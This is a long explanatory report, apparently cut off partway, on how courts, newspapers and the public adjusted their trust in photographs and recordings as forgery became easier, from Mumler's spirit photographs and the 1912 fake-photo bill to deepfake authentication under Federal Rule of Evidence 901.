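# How societies adjusted their trust when photographs, sound and video became easy to fake

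## What does it mean to trust a medium, and how would a loss of trust show?

Photography became public in 1839, sound recording in 1877 and projected film in the 1890s. People soon used each as evidence, and forgery followed in every case. Since the late 2010s AI software has made convincing forgery easy, and many writers expect the public to stop believing recordings as a result. Others expect trust to shift towards newspapers, courts and other bodies that vouch for what they show, or expect people to get better at judging what to doubt. Something similar happened with photographs in the nineteenth century, so these predictions can be partly tested against history.

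In this report, a *recording* is a photograph, sound recording, film or video made by a device that registers light or sound. A *fabricated recording* is one that someone has altered, staged or generated to show something that did not happen, and then passed off as real. A *deepfake* is a realistic fabricated image, video or audio clip made with AI. The definition of a fabricated recording includes staging because a photograph that accurately records a scene can still deceive if someone arranged the scene and captioned it as if they had found it that way.

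*Testimony* is a statement that a source asks others to believe on the source's word. If a neighbour says that the shop burned down and you believe her, you rely on her honesty and eyesight. *Authentication* means showing that an item is what the person offering it says it is. A witness might do this by swearing that a photograph shows a crossroads as it looked on the day of a crash. *Provenance* is the history of a recording, meaning who made it, with what, and who has handled or changed it since. Good provenance helps with authentication but isn't always necessary, since someone who knows the crossroads can vouch for a photograph of it without knowing who took it.

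To trust a medium is to rely on it without checking each item. In *Seeing is not believing*, Fallis explains that people need such sources because they have limited time and energy and cannot be everywhere, and that video is often the next best thing to having been there. If trust saves effort, a loss of trust ought to show up as extra effort. People would make checks they used to skip, or stop using recordings for jobs where checking takes too much work. These changes are easier to observe than people's feelings about photographs. Someone who tells a pollster that you can't believe any picture these days may still buy a used car on the basis of photographs.

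### Why recordings gained special standing

Someone drawing a street can include only what they have noticed or imagined, so if they are mistaken or dishonest, the drawing will be wrong in the same way. A camera records whatever reflects enough light, even if the photographer didn't notice it. Talbot, one of photography's inventors, described this effect beside a view of an Oxford college in *The Pencil of Nature* (1844). He wrote that a photographer who examines his picture with a lens, perhaps long afterwards, often finds things "he had no notion of at the time", such as inscriptions, posters, or a distant clock dial showing when he took the picture. Talbot also imagined an owner producing a photograph of his china in court against a thief, but he left it to lawyers to guess what the judge and jury would make of it.

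A clock dial in a photograph is good evidence of the time because the photographer never thought about it. *Deepfakes*, Cavedon-Taylor's survey of the philosophical literature, quotes the philosopher Richard Moran at length on how this differs from testimony. Moran argues that a picture of what happened in the park keeps all its value as evidence even if we learn that the photographer isn't offering it as a true record, whereas a speaker's words are a reason for belief only because the speaker asserts them. Philosophers dispute how independent a photograph is of the people who make it, since somebody has to build the camera, develop the plate and write the caption.

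*The Image of Objectivity* (Daston and Galison, 1992) traces the same contrast in the sciences through atlases, the volumes of reference pictures from which anatomists or botanists learn what a normal specimen looks like. Eighteenth-century atlas makers thought their job was to select, combine and even improve specimens, and they were proud of the judgement this took. By the late nineteenth century, many of their successors saw that judgement as a temptation. Under the newer ideal, which Daston and Galison call *mechanical objectivity*, the scientist holds back his own interpretation and leaves the picture, as far as possible, to a machine or a fixed routine, so that the theories he favours don't influence it.

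Some people went to great lengths to keep their own interpretation out of scientific images. M. Allen Starr published photographs of nerve cells in 1896 and wrote that he did so because drawings "involve a personal element of interpretation". Erwin Christeller, whose atlas of diseased organs appeared in 1927, left frayed edges of tissue visible in his plates to show that he had not tidied them. He preferred photographs as proof even though their colours were cruder than those of a drawing. Photographs appealed mainly because they did not depend on someone who might want the subject to look a certain way. Resemblance cannot have been the main attraction, since a skilled painter could sometimes get closer to how the thing looked. A fabricated recording does depend on such a person, but it still appears to have been made by a machine.

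Doctors had to decide early on how far to trust X-rays. According to Daston and Galison, the photograph had by 1900 an "ineradicable glow of veracity" even among people who knew better, and surgeons feared its effect in malpractice suits. An operator could make a deformity look worse than it was by misplacing the plate, carelessly or on purpose. One New York doctor wanted witnesses to swear to exactly where the instruments and the patient were. Other doctors wanted experts to interpret the picture for the jury, or urged surgeons to learn the technique and read the plates themselves. A more hostile group preferred to reject X-rays and go back to clinical experience.

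### Three outcomes and what each predicts

The quarrel over X-rays already contained much of the later argument about forgery. The hostile doctors wanted something like *collapse*, in which people stop relying on a kind of recording altogether once they learn that it is easy to forge. People who reacted this way would show *blanket scepticism*, doubting real and fabricated recordings alike. Writers have forecast collapse more than once. In *Deepfakes and the Epistemic Apocalypse*, Habgood-Coote (2023) quotes a New York World column of 1869 asking who could now "trust the accuracy of a photograph", and an Atlantic article of 2018 warning that fabricated video would destroy faith in a common reality. The recent literature is full of similar forecasts for courts and elections, but *Can deepfakes manipulate us?*, a review of the evidence on deepfakes and manipulation, describes much of that literature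 as speculation.

The demand for sworn witnesses and experts suggests a *move to institutions*, in which people keep using recordings but place their trust in whoever vouches for them. Cavedon-Taylor reports a similar argument from the philosopher Keith Raymond Harris, who concedes that deepfakes may make footage less valuable on its own but expects it to keep most of its value when it comes from an appropriate source.

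Surgeons who learned to read the plates were aiming for *calibrated scepticism*, meaning doubt that matches the real chance of forgery. If people are calibrated, about 80% of the recordings they consider 80% likely to be authentic really are.

Each outcome predicts different behaviour:

| | In court | In the news | In private life |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collapse | Lawyers stop offering recordings, or juries ignore even well-attested ones | Editors stop printing photographs as proof, and readers take them as decoration | People stop relying on snapshots, voice messages and sellers' photographs |
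| Move to institutions | Judges want a sworn witness or documented provenance, and exclude recordings that nobody vouches for | Readers believe a picture in one newspaper and doubt the same picture in another | People ask who sent a recording before they consider what it shows |
| Calibrated scepticism | Scrutiny rises with the ease of forgery and the motive for it | Readers doubt a sensational or convenient picture more than a dull one | Family snapshots keep their standing, while pictures from strangers with something to sell lose some |

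Private life is probably where a collapse of trust would show most clearly. A court may keep admitting photographs out of habit or because its rules require it, but nobody makes a grandparent keep photographs on the mantelpiece or a buyer trust a seller's pictures. A shift of trust from the medium to institutions would also explain least here, because no institution vouches for a cousin's holiday photographs.

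### A worked example: the official and the bribe

Fallis (2020), in *The Epistemic Threat of Deepfakes*, argues that deepfakes reduce the amount of information that videos carry. He uses a definition from the philosopher Brian Skyrms, in which a signal carries the information that something is true if the signal is more probable when it is true than when it is false. The signal carries more information when the gap between those two probabilities is wider. Fallis compares videos to the stripes of a coral snake, from which a predator learns less about venom as harmless snakes with similar stripes become more common.

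The *likelihood ratio* puts a number on the gap. It is how much more probable a piece of evidence is if a claim is true than if it is false, and it converts old odds into new ones:

odds after the evidence = odds before × likelihood ratio

A hypothetical official may have accepted a bribe. Before any video appears, the chance that he did is 1%, or odds of 1 to 99. If he took the money, the probability that a video of it surfaces is 0.2. If he did not, the probability that a convincing fake surfaces is 0.001. The likelihood ratio is 0.2 divided by 0.001, which is 200. When a video surfaces, the odds become 200 to 99, so a reasonable viewer's belief in the bribe rises from 1% to about 67%.

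The video is strong evidence here mainly because a convincing fake is so unlikely, and cost is one reason for that. Axios' *Philosophers tackle deepfakes* (2019) pointed out that people generally trust video partly because faking it takes money and time. Suppose cheap forgery raises the chance of a convincing fake from 0.001 to 0.02. The ratio falls to 10, the odds become 10 to 99, and the same video raises belief to only about 9%.

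Among 100,000 such officials, 1,000 took bribes, and 200 of those appear in real videos. Of the 99,000 honest ones, 99 appear in fakes before forgery becomes easy, and 1,980 do afterward. The number of real videos stays the same, but a video chosen at random is much less likely to be real.

On these numbers, a fall from 67% to 9% is the correct response, even though it looks like a collapse of trust. A viewer who still believes at 67% has not noticed that forgery became easy. One who treats every video as worthless stays at 1% and ignores evidence that made the bribe about nine times more likely. To tell a collapse of trust from a correct adjustment, one therefore needs to know how common fakes are as well as how far belief has fallen.

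Suppose a news outlet checks the videos it receives and publishes every real one but only one fake in twenty. For an honest official, the chance that a fake appears there is 0.02 divided by 20, or 0.001 again, so the ratio returns to 200 and belief to about 67%. This happens even though the forgers are as busy as before and viewers may be no better at spotting fakes. But viewers do need to know how well the outlet checks. If it publishes half the fakes it receives, the ratio is only 20 and belief should rise only to about 17%. Trust that moves to an institution is therefore poorly calibrated if the audience overestimates its checking.

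How much to trust a recording depends partly on what it shows, because forgers choose their subjects. In *Real Fakes*, Harris (2022) compares a video of a politician uttering a slur with one of the same politician uttering a platitude. Software can produce either, but the possibility of fakery undermines trust in the first much more, presumably because few people would bother to forge the second.

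The rate of forgery does not have to keep rising. In an argument that Cavedon-Taylor summarises, Paloma Atencia-Linares and Marc Artiga compare fakes with animal mimics and say that if fakes proliferated completely, viewers would ignore videos and fakes would no longer spread false information. This is a decent reason to doubt a total collapse of trust, at least where forgers want their audience to believe them. But Harris describes propagandists who put out incompatible stories so that people hesitate to believe anything, and they lose nothing when viewers stop trusting video.

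### What the historical record leaves out

Applying this test to the past introduces a selection effect, because historians can study only the fakes that somebody caught. Muchnic (2005) quotes Theodore Rousseau of the Metropolitan Museum of Art as saying that we can discuss only the bad art forgeries, because "the good ones are still hanging on the walls".

Some faked photographs also went undetected for a very long time. At Gettysburg in 1863, the photographer Alexander Gardner and his colleague Timothy O'Sullivan photographed a dead Confederate soldier, then moved him more than 40 yards to what they took to be a sharpshooter's position and photographed him again. The two pictures are among the most famous of the American Civil War. Gardner's caption described a sharpshooter who had died slowly, thinking of his family. The National Archives' *The true story behind the Gettysburg sharpshooter*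 reports that historians did not question the captions for over a hundred years, until William Frassanito examined the photographs in 1975. HistoryNet dates the discovery to 1961, when the illustrator Frederick Ray noticed the same corpse in two places.

Detecting a fake also depends partly on luck. A well-known picture of General Grant on horseback at City Point, Virginia, is a composite that Levin Handy made in 1902. The Metropolitan Museum of Art's *General Ulysses Grant at City Point* lists its parts, all from 1864 negatives: Grant's head, another general's body, and a camp for Confederate prisoners. After a researcher asked about the picture, Library of Congress staff worked this out from items in the library's own collections. If the originals had been lost, the composite might still pass as genuine. Even a suspicious viewer can miss part of a deception. Eugène Appert made montages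 of atrocities by the Paris Commune in 1871, and Habgood-Coote notes that a historian in the 1930s took them for real photographs of staged events.

People remember the fakes that an editor, archivist or court caught, so a history assembled from scandals will probably make institutions look better at detecting fakes than they were. Historians also cannot judge how well calibrated people's trust was, because nobody knows what share of the photographs in circulation in 1870 were fabricated. A Parisian who believed them with 80% confidence could have been too trusting or not trusting enough. Experiments avoid this problem because the researcher knows which items are fake. For the nineteenth century, historians can at most check whether trust changed in the expected direction, for instance whether doubt grew faster where forgery was easier or more profitable.

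Nor did anybody survey trust in photographs at the time; modern opinion polling began only in the 1930s. Court rulings, newspapers' rules, trade magazines and sales show how people used photographs, which is useful evidence if trust means reliance. They are much weaker evidence of private belief. The New York World column of 1869 is good evidence that one newspaper thought the alarm worth printing, but it doesn't show whether readers looked any differently at the portraits in their own parlours.

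## Did people ever believe that photographs could not lie?

Photographers altered their pictures almost from the start, often openly, and customers paid them for it. Yet the New York World columnist who asked in 1869 who could still trust a photograph claimed that people had until then treasured photographs "in a belief that, like figures, they could not lie", according to the passage quoted in *Deepfakes and the Epistemic Apocalypse*. If the columnist was right, people trusted photographs for about thirty years and then lost that trust, which would be a precedent for those who expect deepfakes to destroy trust in video.

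### How photographers altered their pictures

Early negatives reacted so strongly to blue light that an exposure long enough to record a hillside or a beach left the sky blank. Many photographers took a second negative for the sky and combined the two in one print. Gustave Le Gray composed seascapes this way, and Smithsonian magazine's *What the History of ‘Spirit Photography’ Portends for the Future* notes that he reused the same clouds in different pictures.

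Portrait studios employed painters to colour prints and retouchers, many of them women, to soften wrinkles and reshape noses. By the 1850s exhibitors were hanging retouched photographs, sometimes next to the originals. Photographic societies in London and Paris tried to keep retouched prints out of their exhibitions, so some of their members must have thought photographs should not be retouched. Peter Manseau, a historian at the National Museum of American History, told Smithsonian magazine that at the time "there was no understanding that an image should be objective". That may be true of people who bought portraits, but it is hard to reconcile with the attempted bans.

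In 1857 the photographer George Washington Wilson made group portraits of people who had never met as a group. He photographed society figures one at a time, cut them out of the prints, arranged them as a crowd and photographed the collage. His gallerist reported "numerous inquiries as to when and where all these people had been collected". The inquiries are good evidence that viewers in the 1850s could mistake a composite for a photograph of a real gathering, though a gallerist with prints to sell had some reason to repeat the story.

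Double exposure began as an accident. Photographers reused the glass plates that they coated with light-sensitive chemicals. If they cleaned a plate badly, the old picture could appear faintly behind the new one. To get the same effect on purpose, a photographer exposed one plate twice and gave the second figure too little light to look solid.

Some early fakes were jokes or complaints. Hippolyte Bayard, who felt that Louis Daguerre had beaten him to the credit for inventing photography, posed for his own camera as a man who had drowned himself. In 1865 a false rumour spread that Jefferson Davis, the defeated Confederate president, had tried to escape in petticoats, and photographers pasted his head onto pictures of a woman. People who laughed at these composites presumably knew that they were fake.

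### The case against William Mumler

William Mumler, an engraver for a Boston jeweller, took photographs as a hobby. In 1861 by his own account, or 1862 according to other histories, he photographed himself and found the faint figure of a girl in the picture. A photographer friend told him that the glass probably still carried an old image, and Mumler repeated this to anyone who asked. Jay's *A Case of Spirits* (2020) recounts that Mumler then showed the print to a spiritualist, a believer in communication with the dead, and withheld the explanation as a joke. Two spiritualist newspapers printed the story. People crowded into the studio for portraits of their own, and Mumler soon gave up engraving.

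Sceptics visited Mumler too. A well-known photographer named Black, whose staff had laughed at the idea, offered Mumler $50 to produce a ghost photograph while he watched. Black inspected the glass, carried the plate holder himself and watched the plate develop, and a man appeared on it, leaning on Black's shoulder. A Philadelphia doctor, Henry Child, brought his own plates, engraved with a diamond to prevent swapping, and ghosts appeared on two of them. Jay takes these stories from Mumler's memoir, so they need some caution, but several witnesses later told similar ones in court.

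Mumler's trouble in Boston began when sitters recognised living people among the spirits in his photographs. *Why the U.S. was so obsessed with 'ghost photos'* (Strochlic, 2025) reports that a former client saw his own wife, who was in good health, as the spirit in someone else's portrait. Even spiritualists turned against Mumler, and in 1868 he moved to New York.

There P. V. Hickey, a science reporter for the World, paid $10 for a set of ghost portraits, concluded that ordinary photographic methods explained them, and complained to the mayor. The mayor assigned the city marshal, Joseph Tooker, to investigate. Tooker went to Mumler's studio in disguise and under a false name, according to BackStory's *Segment from Haunted Histories*, and later arrested him. Manson (2008), in *Appealing Subjects*, reproduces an 1875 legal treatise that sets out the charges. Prosecutors accused Mumler of getting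 ten dollars from Tooker by false pretences, of habitually cheating the public, and of stealing the money by "trick or device". Mumler had told Tooker that the pictures involved no deception and that Tooker would come to recognise the shadowy face as a relative's or a friend's.

The prosecution never found out how Mumler worked. The magistrate, Justice Dowling, had refused to let anyone seize Mumler's equipment. The photographer Hull complained about this to the Philadelphia Photographer that year in *New York Correspondence*. The prosecution's experts therefore made ghost photographs of their own. Oscar Mason's neatest method used mica, a transparent mineral. He copied a figure onto a small piece and mounted it on a stick with a pin's point. While focusing, a photographer could slip the mica into the camera so that it threw the figure onto the sensitive plate, then remove it along with the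 plate's shield. Child's engraved plates would not have prevented this, since the trick works on any plate, and neither would watching the darkroom.

Mason also made ghost portraits for half a dozen people who had agreed to be tricked. They watched the whole process, from the cleaning of the glass to the development of the negative, and one of them understood photography, but all swore that they could not find the trick. Abraham Bogardus did the same to the showman P. T. Barnum, who asked for a spirit photograph with no "humbug" and received a portrait of himself with the late Abraham Lincoln. When the defence asked Barnum about Joice Heth, an elderly Black woman he had bought and exhibited as George Washington's nurse, he admitted giving his curiosities "a little drapery at times".

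Respectable witnesses testified for Mumler. John Edmonds, a former judge of the state supreme court and a committed spiritualist, had paid for two sittings and was satisfied, though he would not say that spirits had produced the figures. The manufacturer David Hopkins said he had gone in thinking Mumler a fraud and come out convinced. Gurney, a photographer for twenty-eight years, had watched the process and found no trick. Other customers recognised their dead in the pictures, including Elmer Terry, who identified a boy of four who had died twenty years earlier.

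Hull thought these recognitions worthless. The figures were so dim, he wrote, that finding a likeness took imagination "of the highest order". One widower had not recognised his wife until a believer told him that the ghost looked like her. Hull also checked that picture for inconsistencies, much as a modern image analyst might. The shadow fell on the wrong side of the ghost's face. Her arm hung straight down, although she was supposed to be reaching round the sitter with a bouquet, so Hull suspected that the figure came from an old picture.

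The two closing speeches had little to do with photography. John Townsend, for the defence, asked whether 11 million American spiritualists could all be insane, and reminded the court that the witch of Endor had raised Samuel's spirit in the Bible. Elbridge Gerry, for the prosecution, argued that the law presumes such things impossible, so Mumler had to prove them. He also said that Mumler's customers had believed in spirits before they sat for him, and that Mumler was skilled enough to deceive experienced photographers too.

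Dowling released Mumler on 3 May 1869, after a preliminary hearing that lasted seven days, according to the American Museum of Photography's *The Mumler Mystery*. He only had to decide whether to send the case to a grand jury. He said he might be morally convinced of trickery, but the prosecution had failed to make out its complaint. Hull was furious. He pointed out that a court can convict a murderer without knowing whether the killer fired from behind a fence or a tree, and a grand jury needs only probable cause.

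Hull had a point, but the photographers had shown that a ghost could turn up in a portrait when no spirit was in the room, even if the sitter watched closely. In the terms of the earlier bribery example, that pushes the likelihood ratio of a ghost photograph close to 1, so the picture is hardly any evidence of a spirit. It doesn't prove the charge, because it doesn't show what Mumler did to Tooker's plate.

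The World published its warning the next day. The paper had a stake in the case, since its own reporter had brought the complaint and lost. The columnist worried less about ghosts than about private reputations and future historians, now that photographs could be made to lie "with a most deceiving exactness", and imagined a photograph of the famous preacher Henry Ward Beecher in a woman's embrace. The comparison with the saying "figures cannot lie" also weakens the claim that people had believed photographs incapable of lying, because people can repeat a saying without relying on it. New Yorkers surely knew that figures could be false, since Tammany Hall, the political machine behind the mayor, was notoriously corrupt.

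### What happened to Mumler and to belief in spirit photographs

Mumler's defence cost $3,000, and he never recovered financially. He left court without a studio or the money to start another, went back to Boston and took spirit photographs at home. In the early 1870s Mary Todd Lincoln sat for him and received a picture of her husband's ghost with its hands on her shoulders. Mumler later did better as an inventor. Manson shows that when he died in 1884, a photographic journal praised his printing process and mentioned the spirit photographs only in the last sentence.

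News of how to fake spirit photographs spread quickly. By July 1869, *A Swindling Spiritualist* in New Zealand's Grey River Argus had reported that the New York court had seen pictures made by ordinary methods that were just as curious as Mumler's. Photographic magazines described dozens of ways to make such fakes. Even so, a London studio began producing spirit photographs in 1872. In Paris in 1875, the photographer Édouard Buguet confessed to fraud, demonstrated his methods in court and received a year in prison. Many of his followers still refused to believe that he had cheated them.

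Interest in spirit photographs faded later in the nineteenth century and revived when the First World War left so many people bereaved. In the early 1920s, Patrick and Smith wrote in *The Case Against Spirit Photographs* that interest was "at least as keen as ever". They often met people whose belief in spiritualism came largely from such pictures. Arthur Conan Doyle, the creator of Sherlock Holmes, believed in them, and in 1920 he published two girls' faked photographs of fairies as genuine. In 1922 a newspaper asked in a headline whether Sherlock Holmes was "hopelessly crazy".

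These customers are weaker evidence of naive trust in cameras than they seem. Manseau suspects that many took spirit photographs seriously but not literally, and valued the comfort they gave. A widow who kept one on her dresser may not have treated it as proof of anything. Buguet's loyal followers still believed in his pictures after he had disowned them, so their belief can hardly have depended on faith in photography.

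### Appert's pictures of the Paris Commune

Most people had firm views about ghosts before they saw a picture of one. Eugène Appert, a Paris portrait photographer, instead made pictures of events that his customers already knew had happened. In the spring of 1871 a revolutionary government, the Commune, held Paris until the French army crushed it. The Communards shot hostages, including priests, and after their defeat Appert sold a series of pictures called *Les Crimes de la Commune*.

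He had photographed none of the killings. According to *Deepfakes and the Epistemic Apocalypse*, he photographed the streets where they had happened, photographed actors separately in suitable poses, and replaced the actors' heads with those of real Communards. He then combined the figures with the background and hid the joins with paint and retouching. The captions listed the people shown and gave precise dates. One print of the massacre of Dominican friars from Arcueil also gives an address on the route d'Italie and the time, half past four.

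Nobody knows how many buyers thought a camera had been present. Habgood-Coote thinks it likely that people who knew nothing of photographic tricks took the pictures seriously, and the pictures still partly deceived a historian sixty years later. The captions encouraged belief by giving the time to the half-hour, a detail that mere illustrations didn't need. But a Parisian who had read about the friars' deaths could buy the print as an illustration, much as newspaper readers looked at engravings of battles. That buyer would be right that the massacre had happened but could still be badly misled about who took part, because Appert decided whose heads to add.

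### An exploded notion and a Senate bill

By the end of the nineteenth century, newspapers were treating it as common knowledge that photographs could be unreliable. In 1897 the New-York Tribune listed the saying that photographs never lie among "the growing host of exploded notions", and added that the methods of making them lie were more varied than most people suspected. PetaPixel's *113 Years Ago, the US Tried to Outlaw Fake Photographs* quotes the passage at length. A nineteenth-century law journal also warned that admitting photographs on the assumption that they cannot lie would set "a dangerous precedent", according to an extract from the Center for History and New Media.

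Criminals also used fake photographs. In 1891 Chicago police arrested a gang that sold fake nude pictures of society women, and in 1905 another gang was using what a report called "indecent trick photographs" for blackmail. But the bill that finally came before Congress was a response to fake photographs made as holiday souvenirs.

Visitors to Washington in 1911 could buy a postcard with a faked photograph of themselves shaking hands with President William Howard Taft in the White House. Dominion's *Faked Photographs* (1912), a New Zealand newspaper's reprint of a report from Washington, says that honeymooning couples were especially keen on them. A prosecutor told the photographer to leave Taft out, the photographer appealed to the White House, and Taft backed the prosecutor. No law forbade the pictures, so officials relied almost entirely on pressure. The same report mentions a fake of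 Theodore Roosevelt chatting with the driver of a coal wagon. Roosevelt didn't mind being shown with the driver, but he insisted that the meeting had never happened, and the sales stopped.

The people who bought the postcards knew they had never met Taft, but people at home might not. In 1912 the authorities found one of these pictures on a fugitive wanted for people trafficking, who had reportedly used it to win his victims' trust. The Justice Department drafted a bill. Senator Henry Cabot Lodge, who had reportedly come across a photograph of himself with a stranger, introduced it on 29 July.

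Pessimists Archive's *The 1912 War on Fake Photos* describes a bill that would have made it a crime to make or show a "fraudulent or untrue photograph" of people without their prior permission, or to sell or publish one. The ban extended to any picture that purported to be a photograph. The penalty was up to six months in jail or a fine of up to $1,000. A portrait retouched at the sitter's request would have been legal, but a joke picture might not have been. On a plain reading, the bill covered the composites that the New-York Tribune printed in September 1912, which showed the three presidential candidates riding an elephant, a donkey and a moose. A Pennsylvania newspaper welcomed the bill as a cure for "photographic crimes", but the magazine American Photography called it "indefensible" and said it would expose photographers and publishers to endless blackmailing lawsuits.

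The bill did not become law. Pessimists Archive says that the Senate apparently never voted on it, but cites no congressional record. Any bill still pending would have lapsed with that Congress on 4 March 1913, the day Woodrow Wilson succeeded Taft. A Pennsylvania newspaper of 7 March gives some contemporary support for the bill's failure. Freethink's *America tried to ban fake photos in 1912* reproduces it as evidence that Washington's photographers had gone back to selling fakes, now with Wilson in them.

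### When was the innocent age?

There is evidence that people believed early photographs. When New Yorkers first saw daguerreotypes, the earliest widely used photographs, the editor Lewis Gaylord Clark found their perfection almost unbelievable and compared them to a looking glass, which cannot show someone who is not there, according to Macmillan's *Lincoln's Smile and Other Enigmas*. The art historian Michael Leja told Strochlic that Mumler was key in introducing the idea that photographs might be fraudulent. He points to visitors who found Civil War photographs in New York galleries almost unbearably real, and says that before Mumler photography "was truth".

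Leja's visitors did believe what they saw, and they were mostly right to, because the bodies were real even when a photographer had moved one. But people can believe a particular picture without thinking that photographs in general can't lie. Well before Mumler's hearing, the Boston press denounced him, and then Barnum's *The Humbugs of the World* (1865) gave him a whole chapter. The attempts to ban retouched prints from exhibitions suggest that people worried about photographs in general even earlier.

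The period when people supposedly trusted photographs also changes from one account to the next. In 1869 the World thought it had lasted until that week. The Tribune of 1897 allowed that the old saying might have been true "when photography was new and undeveloped", which would put the period in the years that the World's columnist and Leja describe, or even earlier. In 1985 the Whole Earth Review announced that digital retouching meant "the end of photography as evidence of anything", which implied that photographs had been sound evidence until then. Writers who announce the end of trust seem to rely on a recent past in which everyone trusted photographs, but they rarely offer much evidence for it.

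Some people probably knew far more about the tricks than others. A photographer in the 1850s knew how to add a sky, while Wilson's admirers asked where the party had been held. Even people who knew that tricks existed could not always spot one. Gurney had worked with cameras for twenty-eight years and still could not catch Mumler. General warnings also did little to protect the people whom fakes were meant to deceive. The trafficker's picture with Taft helped him only because his victims believed it, fifteen years after the Tribune had declared the old saying dead.

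## How have courts decided which recordings to believe?

Judges leave better records of their doubts than newspaper readers or portrait sitters do, because a judge has to rule when one side objects to a photograph, and appeal courts publish their reasons. American judges were examining photographs by the 1850s, and many of these were copies of documents. In *Luco v. United States*, from the Supreme Court's 1859 term, the justices used photographic copies to compare the signatures and seal on a supposed Mexican land grant in California with genuine ones, and concluded that the grant was a forgery. Lawyers soon offered photographs of people, wounds and places too, and judges had to decide what sort of evidence a photograph was.

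### The sun as a witness

The Supreme Court of Georgia took the most trusting view of photographs in *Franklin v. State* (1882), a murder case. The killer had cut the victim's throat, and the nature of the wound mattered. The body had been buried by the time of the trial, but the prosecution had a photograph of the wound. The court could not conceive of "a more impartial and truthful witness than the sun", whose light had stamped the likeness on the picture, and it expected the photograph to be more accurate than anyone's memory. On that view, a photograph proves things by itself, as a footprint does, and jurors can learn something from it that no witness at the trial knows.

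Other judges trusted photographs less. A year earlier, New York's highest court had upheld the conviction of Edward Cowley, a clergyman, for neglecting a child in his care, after jurors saw photographs of the boy's emaciated body. "The portrait and the photograph may err, and so may the witness," the court wrote, putting photographs on a level with paintings and eyewitness accounts. In 1899 Connecticut's highest court, in an injury suit against a street railway, warned that lack of skill, poor equipment or deliberate manipulation could make a photograph "dangerously misleading".

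By then most American courts treated a photograph as an illustration of somebody's testimony. A *vouching witness*, someone who knew the person or place, swore that the picture was a fair and accurate likeness. The jury treated it like a map the witness had drawn, and the other side could cross-examine her about it. John Henry Wigmore, whose 1904 treatise on evidence American lawyers relied on for generations, wrote that a picture nobody vouched for was "a testimonial nonentity".

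The legal scholar Jennifer Mnookin explains in *The Image of Truth* (1998) why this view prevailed. Some people thought of photography as nature copying itself, others as a craft full of tricks, and judges had no good way to settle the matter. Comparing photographs with maps, models and diagrams let judges avoid the question. Courts already had a routine for maps, where the surveyor swore to the map and the jury looked at it. The comparison also kept witnesses at the centre of the trial. If a photograph could have proved things by itself, there would have been nobody to cross-examine, and jurors might have believed the photograph over any person under oath.

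Mnookin also argues that practice never quite matched the doctrine, because jurors took photographs as proof whatever the judge called them. Talbot's picture of the Oxford college, with its distant clock dial, shows the difficulty. A porter could swear that the picture was a fair likeness of the building without ever having noticed the time on the clock. A jury that needed to know the time would still have looked at the dial, even though no witness had vouched for it.

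The rule protects well against forgery when the witness is honest and was there, but it fails when the witness is sincere and mistaken, like the customers who testified that they recognised their dead in Mumler's portraits.

### When nobody saw what the camera recorded

The vouching rule also excludes recordings that no one can vouch for. A doctor cannot swear that an X-ray is a fair likeness of a bone inside a living leg, because he has not seen the bone. In *Bruce v. Beall* (1897) the Supreme Court of Tennessee nevertheless let a jury see an X-ray of a broken leg after the physician who had made it testified. The court accepted his knowledge of fractures and of the new process as enough.

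Automatic cameras later raised the same problem for ordinary photographs. In *State v. Tatum* (Washington, 1961), a man cashed a forged cheque at a food shop that used a Regiscope, a camera that photographs the cheque and the customer together. The clerk could not remember the customer, but she recognised the shop in the background, and a distributor explained how the device worked. The court upheld the use of the picture. In *United States v. Taylor* (1976), bank robbers locked the staff in the vault before the camera started, so no employee could say whether the film was accurate. A federal appeals court accepted it on testimony about how the camera worked, how the film was removed and developed, and who had kept it since.

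Under what lawyers call the *silent witness theory*, a recording can be evidence in its own right, as the Georgia court had thought in 1882, but only after someone shows that a reliable process produced it. That witness needs to know about the recording equipment but doesn't need to know anything about the events recorded. Surveillance footage often reaches juries this way. The Federal Rules of Evidence, in force since 1975, provide for it in Rule 901(b)(9), which covers evidence that a process or system gives accurate results. The law professor Edward Imwinkelried has called for abolishing that provision. An essay in the Texas Law Review, *On the Potential Abrogation of Federal Rule of Evidence 901(b)(9)*, examines his proposal by studying federal opinions from January 2020 to April 2026.

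Courts demanded more of sound recordings, at least to begin with. In *United States v. McKeever* (1958) a federal trial court in New York required the party offering a tape to show seven things:

1. The device was capable of recording the conversation.
2. Its operator was competent.
3. The recording is authentic and correct.
4. Nobody has changed it, added to it or deleted anything from it.
5. Someone has preserved it in a way that the court can examine.
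6. The speakers are identifiable.
7. The people recorded spoke voluntarily and in good faith, without inducement.

The last requirement concerns how the conversation was obtained, not whether the tape was spliced. If somebody coaxed or bullied the speaker into talking, even an accurate tape can mislead a jury, just as an accurate photograph of a staged scene can.

Many courts adopted the McKeever list and then relaxed it. In *United States v. Biggins* (1977) a federal appeals court reduced it to four points, covering the operator, the equipment, alterations and the identity of the speakers. The court also said it would rarely overturn a judge who had admitted a tape without full proof of these points, if other evidence showed the tape was accurate. Tape was no harder to cut in 1977 than in 1958, when McKeever was decided, so the ease of forgery doesn't explain the change. Judges may have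 relaxed because forged tapes seldom turned up, but that would be a good reason only if courts were good at detecting them.

### The low bar of Rule 901

The general rule on authentication, Rule 901(a), requires very little. Furman (2026), in *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules*, summarises the test as whether there is enough evidence to support a finding that the item is what the party offering it says it is. The judge decides only whether a reasonable jury could find the recording genuine. A judge who thinks there is a 40% chance that a voicemail is real, but can see how a reasonable juror might put it at 60%, should let the jury hear it.

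The low bar makes some sense because the other side can attack the recording in front of the jury, and courts have kept it as forgery has become easier. In a 2019 Colorado case, the appeal judges reasoned that someone can always falsify an electronic recording, but that this did not justify strict rules when nobody had a plausible claim of alteration. In 2024, Maryland's highest court discussed deepfakes and held that a party offering a recording need not rule out every way it could be inauthentic.

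In *Burnley v. Valentin*, a 2026 federal case in Virginia, the rule was applied to an alleged voice clone. The parties were disputing a settlement and an audio recording of a telephone call. The defendant denied being the speaker and called the recording a deepfake. After a hearing, the judge found the recording authentic because a person who knew the defendant's voice recognised it. Daniel Capra, the law professor who drafts for the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026), the panel of judges and lawyers that proposes changes to these rules, commented that such proof is too weak against deepfakes because they can fool people who know the voice. He is surely right. A good clone sounds right to a friend whether or not the call took place, so once there is real reason to suspect cloning, the friend's recognition is only weak evidence that the recording is authentic, with a likelihood ratio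 not far above 1.

### Draft Rule 901(c), step by step

The committee has been studying AI and evidence since 2023, and its answer to deepfakes is a draft addition to Rule 901. The May 2026 version works like this:

1. One side offers a recording in the ordinary way.
2. The other side says that generative AI fabricated some or all of it. To get an inquiry, the challenger must present evidence from which a reasonable person could find that this is so. It is not enough to point out that deepfakes exist. The challenger must also normally give reasonable notice before trial.
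3. If the challenger has no such evidence, the inquiry never starts and the usual low bar applies.
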